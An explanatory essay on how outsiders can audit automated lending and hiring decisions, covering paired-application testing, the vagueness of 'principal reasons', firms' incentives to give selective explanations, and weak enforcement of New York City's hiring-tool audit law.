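A lender has its model, its data and its records of past loans, but a refused applicant usually has only a letter. Suppose the letter lists income, time in the current job and card debt as the reasons. The list is wrong if the model ignored one of these, or if the list omits something that affected the decision, such as religion. An outsider's chance of finding such an error depends mostly on whether they can see only one decision, request many, or inspect the model and its data.

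When the applicant has only one decision, she can check the letter against her own records. If it cites a bankruptcy and she has never been bankrupt, either the lender's data or its stated reason is wrong. She can also compare the letter with anything else the company has told her, as CK did with Dun & Bradstreet. But she can't find out whether the model would have approved her with a different religion on the form, because she can only honestly apply as herself. Reapplying next year wouldn't solve this, because her income and debts will probably have changed too.

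| Access | What an outsider can find wrong | What they still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | A reason that contradicts the applicant's records or another statement by the company | Whether a listed factor mattered, or an unlisted one did |
| Repeated queries | A listed factor with little or no effect, or an unlisted one with a clear effect | The effect of factors nobody thought to test, or whether real applicants face the same model |
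| Model, data and decision records | An input the company didn't mention, or a past score the model doesn't reproduce | One correct ranking of the reasons, if the model is complicated |

Laws that require audits don't always specify which of these an auditor gets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules for hiring tools let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Employers mostly lease these tools, and according to *Null Compliance* (2024), neither they nor the auditors they hire typically have direct access to the vendor's system and training data.

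### How many applications does a test take?

Suppose a lender uses a model like the one that favoured minority religions by 3.7 percentage points, and tells applicants that religion plays no part. An auditor can send the model pairs of applications that differ only in religion. The number of pairs needed is

n = [z₁√ψ + z₂√(ψ − d²)]² / d²

where d is the difference in approval rates and ψ is the share of pairs in which the two applications get different decisions. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level). The value of z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). If 10% of pairs get different decisions, then

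n = [1.96 × √0.10 + 0.84 × √(0.10 − 0.037²)]² / 0.037² ≈ 570

In 570 pairs, the auditor should see about 57 with different decisions, roughly 39 in favour of the minority religion and 18 against it.

A single applicant can't test the lender's claim. Even if she could submit one such pair, both applications would get the same decision nine times out of ten. A split in favour of the minority religion would occur in 6.85% of pairs if the preference is real and in 5% if it isn't, so she would learn very little from seeing one.

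An auditor with access to the model could check whether religion decided a loan applicant's case by rerunning her application with only the religion changed. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, this takes two runs. The test would not show how the lender treats other applicants.

The number of pairs changes a lot with the conditions:

- If 20% of pairs get different decisions, because the model is less consistent, the same 3.7-point effect takes about 1,140 pairs.
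- A 20-point effect takes only about 47 pairs, if a quarter of them get different decisions.
- An auditor who tests 100 factors and applies the Bonferroni correction needs about 1,360 pairs for each factor with a 3.7-point effect.

Arcuschin and colleagues reduced the testing needed for such a search by about a third. They started with a small sample of applications, doubled it at each stage, and stopped testing a factor once the evidence was strong or the factor had almost no chance of reaching significance. This makes the search practical on a model that anyone can query, but a lender would have to agree to have its model tested.

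An audit that finds nothing doesn't clear the lender, because at 80% power one audit in five would miss the 3.7-point preference, and more would miss a smaller one.

### Which reasons are "principal"?

Even an auditor with full access needs to know what the lender's list of reasons means. US credit law requires the "principal reasons" for a refusal, but *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) shows that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines the term well. The official commentary suggests identifying the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either people who just passed or all applicants.

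These can give different answers. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 80.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 34 |
| Time in current job | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Low card debt | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Total | 76 | 81 | 90 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is time in her job (8 points) when she is compared with people who just passed, but income (14 points) when she is compared with all applicants. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. She needs four more points, and the easiest way to get them may be to pay off a card, although she already does better than average on card debt. The lender could name any of these three factors first and defend its choice.

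Barocas and colleagues explain that comparison with an average shows applicants what counted against them, while a counterfactual shows them what to do next. A method that looks for changes an applicant can easily make can therefore hide an important reason. If a decision depended largely on race, the method would leave race out and might lead her to believe that the outcome was under her control.

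Custom also partly determines how many reasons a lender gives. Regulation B sets no firm maximum, but Barocas and colleagues report that lenders normally stop at four. Because the list is short, it matters how a lender counts overlapping factors. Suppose a model takes 5 points from an applicant for each of three features (her card balances, the number of cards she uses and the share of her credit limit she uses) and 8 points for her short time in her job. Her time in the job ranks first if the lender counts every feature separately, but debt ranks first, with 15 points, if the lender groups the three debt features.

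Factors can also interact. If a lender refuses people only when they have both a low income and high debt, a change in either would reverse the decision, and the lender can truthfully name whichever it prefers. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model in which more debt hurts applicants below a certain income and helps those above it. Nobody could tell from the word "debt" on a refusal letter which side of that income level the applicant was on.

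Choosing the "smallest" change also requires a common scale. One lender's data might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed counterfactual explanations for EU law, accepts that many are possible for one decision and suggests that giving several may be more informative than giving only the closest. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that most research still considers only one type of counterfactual explanation.

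The law could remove some of this ambiguity by fixing the comparison group and requiring lenders to report related features together. An auditor could then recompute a lender's list and check whether it was correct. At present, a lender can answer many challenges by saying it used a different method.

### When the explainer has something to lose

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations calculated after a decision can't serve their legal purpose when the people giving and receiving them have conflicting interests. Unlike a developer who wants to fix a model and has every reason to choose the most informative explanation, a bank that expects an applicant to challenge its decision has a reason to choose the one that is hardest to challenge.

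Bordt and colleagues' argument has three main steps. First, the law's purposes require true explanations, since a false one helps nobody contest a decision or do better next time. Second, a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings and often the data it compares the applicant with. It also has some control over the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, which affects the explanations. When they applied four methods to one model's result for one person, the methods disagreed about which of the 12 features mattered most. Third, an outsider can't tell whether the bank chose selectively, because each explanation may be consistent with the decision.

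They add that trust usually depends on repeated dealings. People learn to rely on an adviser whose explanations hold up over time, and the adviser has a reputation to protect. An applicant who gets one letter from a bank can't build up that evidence. Researchers have shown that companies could deliberately produce misleading explanations with such methods.

The second step works better against rankings of factors than against specific counterfactuals. In an example from Bordt and colleagues, a bank tells a man that an extra €10,000 of income would have got him the loan. Rerunning the model once with the higher income can show whether that is true. But the bank can still choose which true counterfactual to send, like the lender that prefers to mention debt. Access to the model can therefore expose a false statement, but it may not expose a selective one.

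Bordt and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that if an examiner can query the model, the explanation is largely redundant and testing the decisions directly is better. That is convincing for an examiner who wants to find discrimination, but an applicant still needs to be told something, and a specific statement gives the examiner a claim to test. Bordt and colleagues think a regulator unwilling to leave the company any discretion must forbid black-box models and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

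### How disclosure laws have worked

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced the most evidence, and it suggests that outsiders often can't tell whether an employer owes them a disclosure. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices telling applicants about an automated hiring tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar count of 19 published audits in the first six months.

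The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same model and only one would have to disclose it. An applicant who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. The fines come to at most $547,500 a year under one reading of the law, while a published audit could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

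Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The documents were often difficult to use:

- In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.
- In 86%, the researchers couldn't find the date on which the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it.
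- In 62%, they couldn't identify the job.
- Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.
- Some audits used invented applicants, including ones whose scores came from a random number generator.

Missing data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so women's selection rate is 90% of men's. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool also rejected 30 people whose sex is unknown, and all were women, the women's rate would be 45 out of 130 and the ratio would fall to 69%. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar worst cases and found that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 80%. The worst case is unlikely, and the share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the rest.

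New York City relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but a candidate who doesn't know that an employer used a tool has no reason to complain. On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit.

Complaints often didn't reach the department. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Staff at the city's 311 hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32.

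The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. A demonstration could be a real improvement if officials, rather than the vendor, choose the applications the tool scores. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and says it expects more aggressive enforcement.

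Illinois employers must report the race and ethnicity of applicants if they rely solely on AI analysis of a video to decide who gets an in-person interview. The state must then check the data for racial bias. It received no data for the year to November 30, 2024, according to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025). Perhaps no employer relied solely on AI, or some did and failed to report it. Employers can also avoid the duty by having a person take part in each decision. As in New York, nobody can tell from the missing reports which happened.

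### Trade secrets, gaming and new versions

One reasonable objection companies have to telling outsiders more is that enough answers would reveal the model. For the essay scorer f = 0.9L + 0.1A, three answers are enough. An average essay scores 0, one with an extra unit of length scores 0.9, and one with an extra unit of argument quality scores 0.1. Barocas and colleagues warn that offering people many explanations, or a tool for trying out changes, creates this risk, and that companies won't adopt methods that fail to protect their models.

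A complicated model would take far more queries to copy, and a list of its main factors reveals much less than unlimited queries do. FICO publishes the approximate share of each category in its scores and remains in business. A company can also show the model to an auditor or court in confidence, which is roughly how EU law handles the conflict. Colorado's new law lets a company withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant that it has withheld something. The applicant then knows that her explanation is incomplete, but only the attorney general can enforce the duty. The state legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

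A second objection is that people will game the score. Students who know that the essay scorer rewards length can pad their essays, and its scores then become a much worse guide to argument quality. Barocas and colleagues reply that gaming is possible because people can change a feature without doing what the decision-maker intended. The lasting remedy is to score things that cause the outcome, such as how well an essay argues, though these are often much harder to measure.

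Secrecy may not prevent gaming. Coaching companies can study which essays score well and sell what they learn, which gives an advantage to students who can pay. The objection that disclosure helps people game the system is stronger for fraud detection, where the people most interested in the factors are often trying to evade detection. Colorado's law makes an exception for disclosures that would compromise fraud prevention programs required by law.

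A true statement can also become outdated when the model changes. A lender may tell an applicant that $5,000 more income would have been enough for approval, then retrain its model before she gets a raise. Barocas and colleagues cite a proposal to treat such a statement as a promise, so that the lender must approve her if she makes the change. This would protect her, but the lender might have to make loans that its new model classifies as too risky. An expiry date on the promise would limit that risk.

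An auditor also needs to know which version of a model was used for a decision. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't interpret differences between the 2023 and 2024 audits of the same tool, because the reports didn't indicate whether the tool had changed. Colorado will require developers to keep version identifiers and logs of changes for at least three years. The law doesn't explicitly require them to keep a working copy of each version, so an auditor might know which version was used to reject an applicant and still be unable to rerun it.
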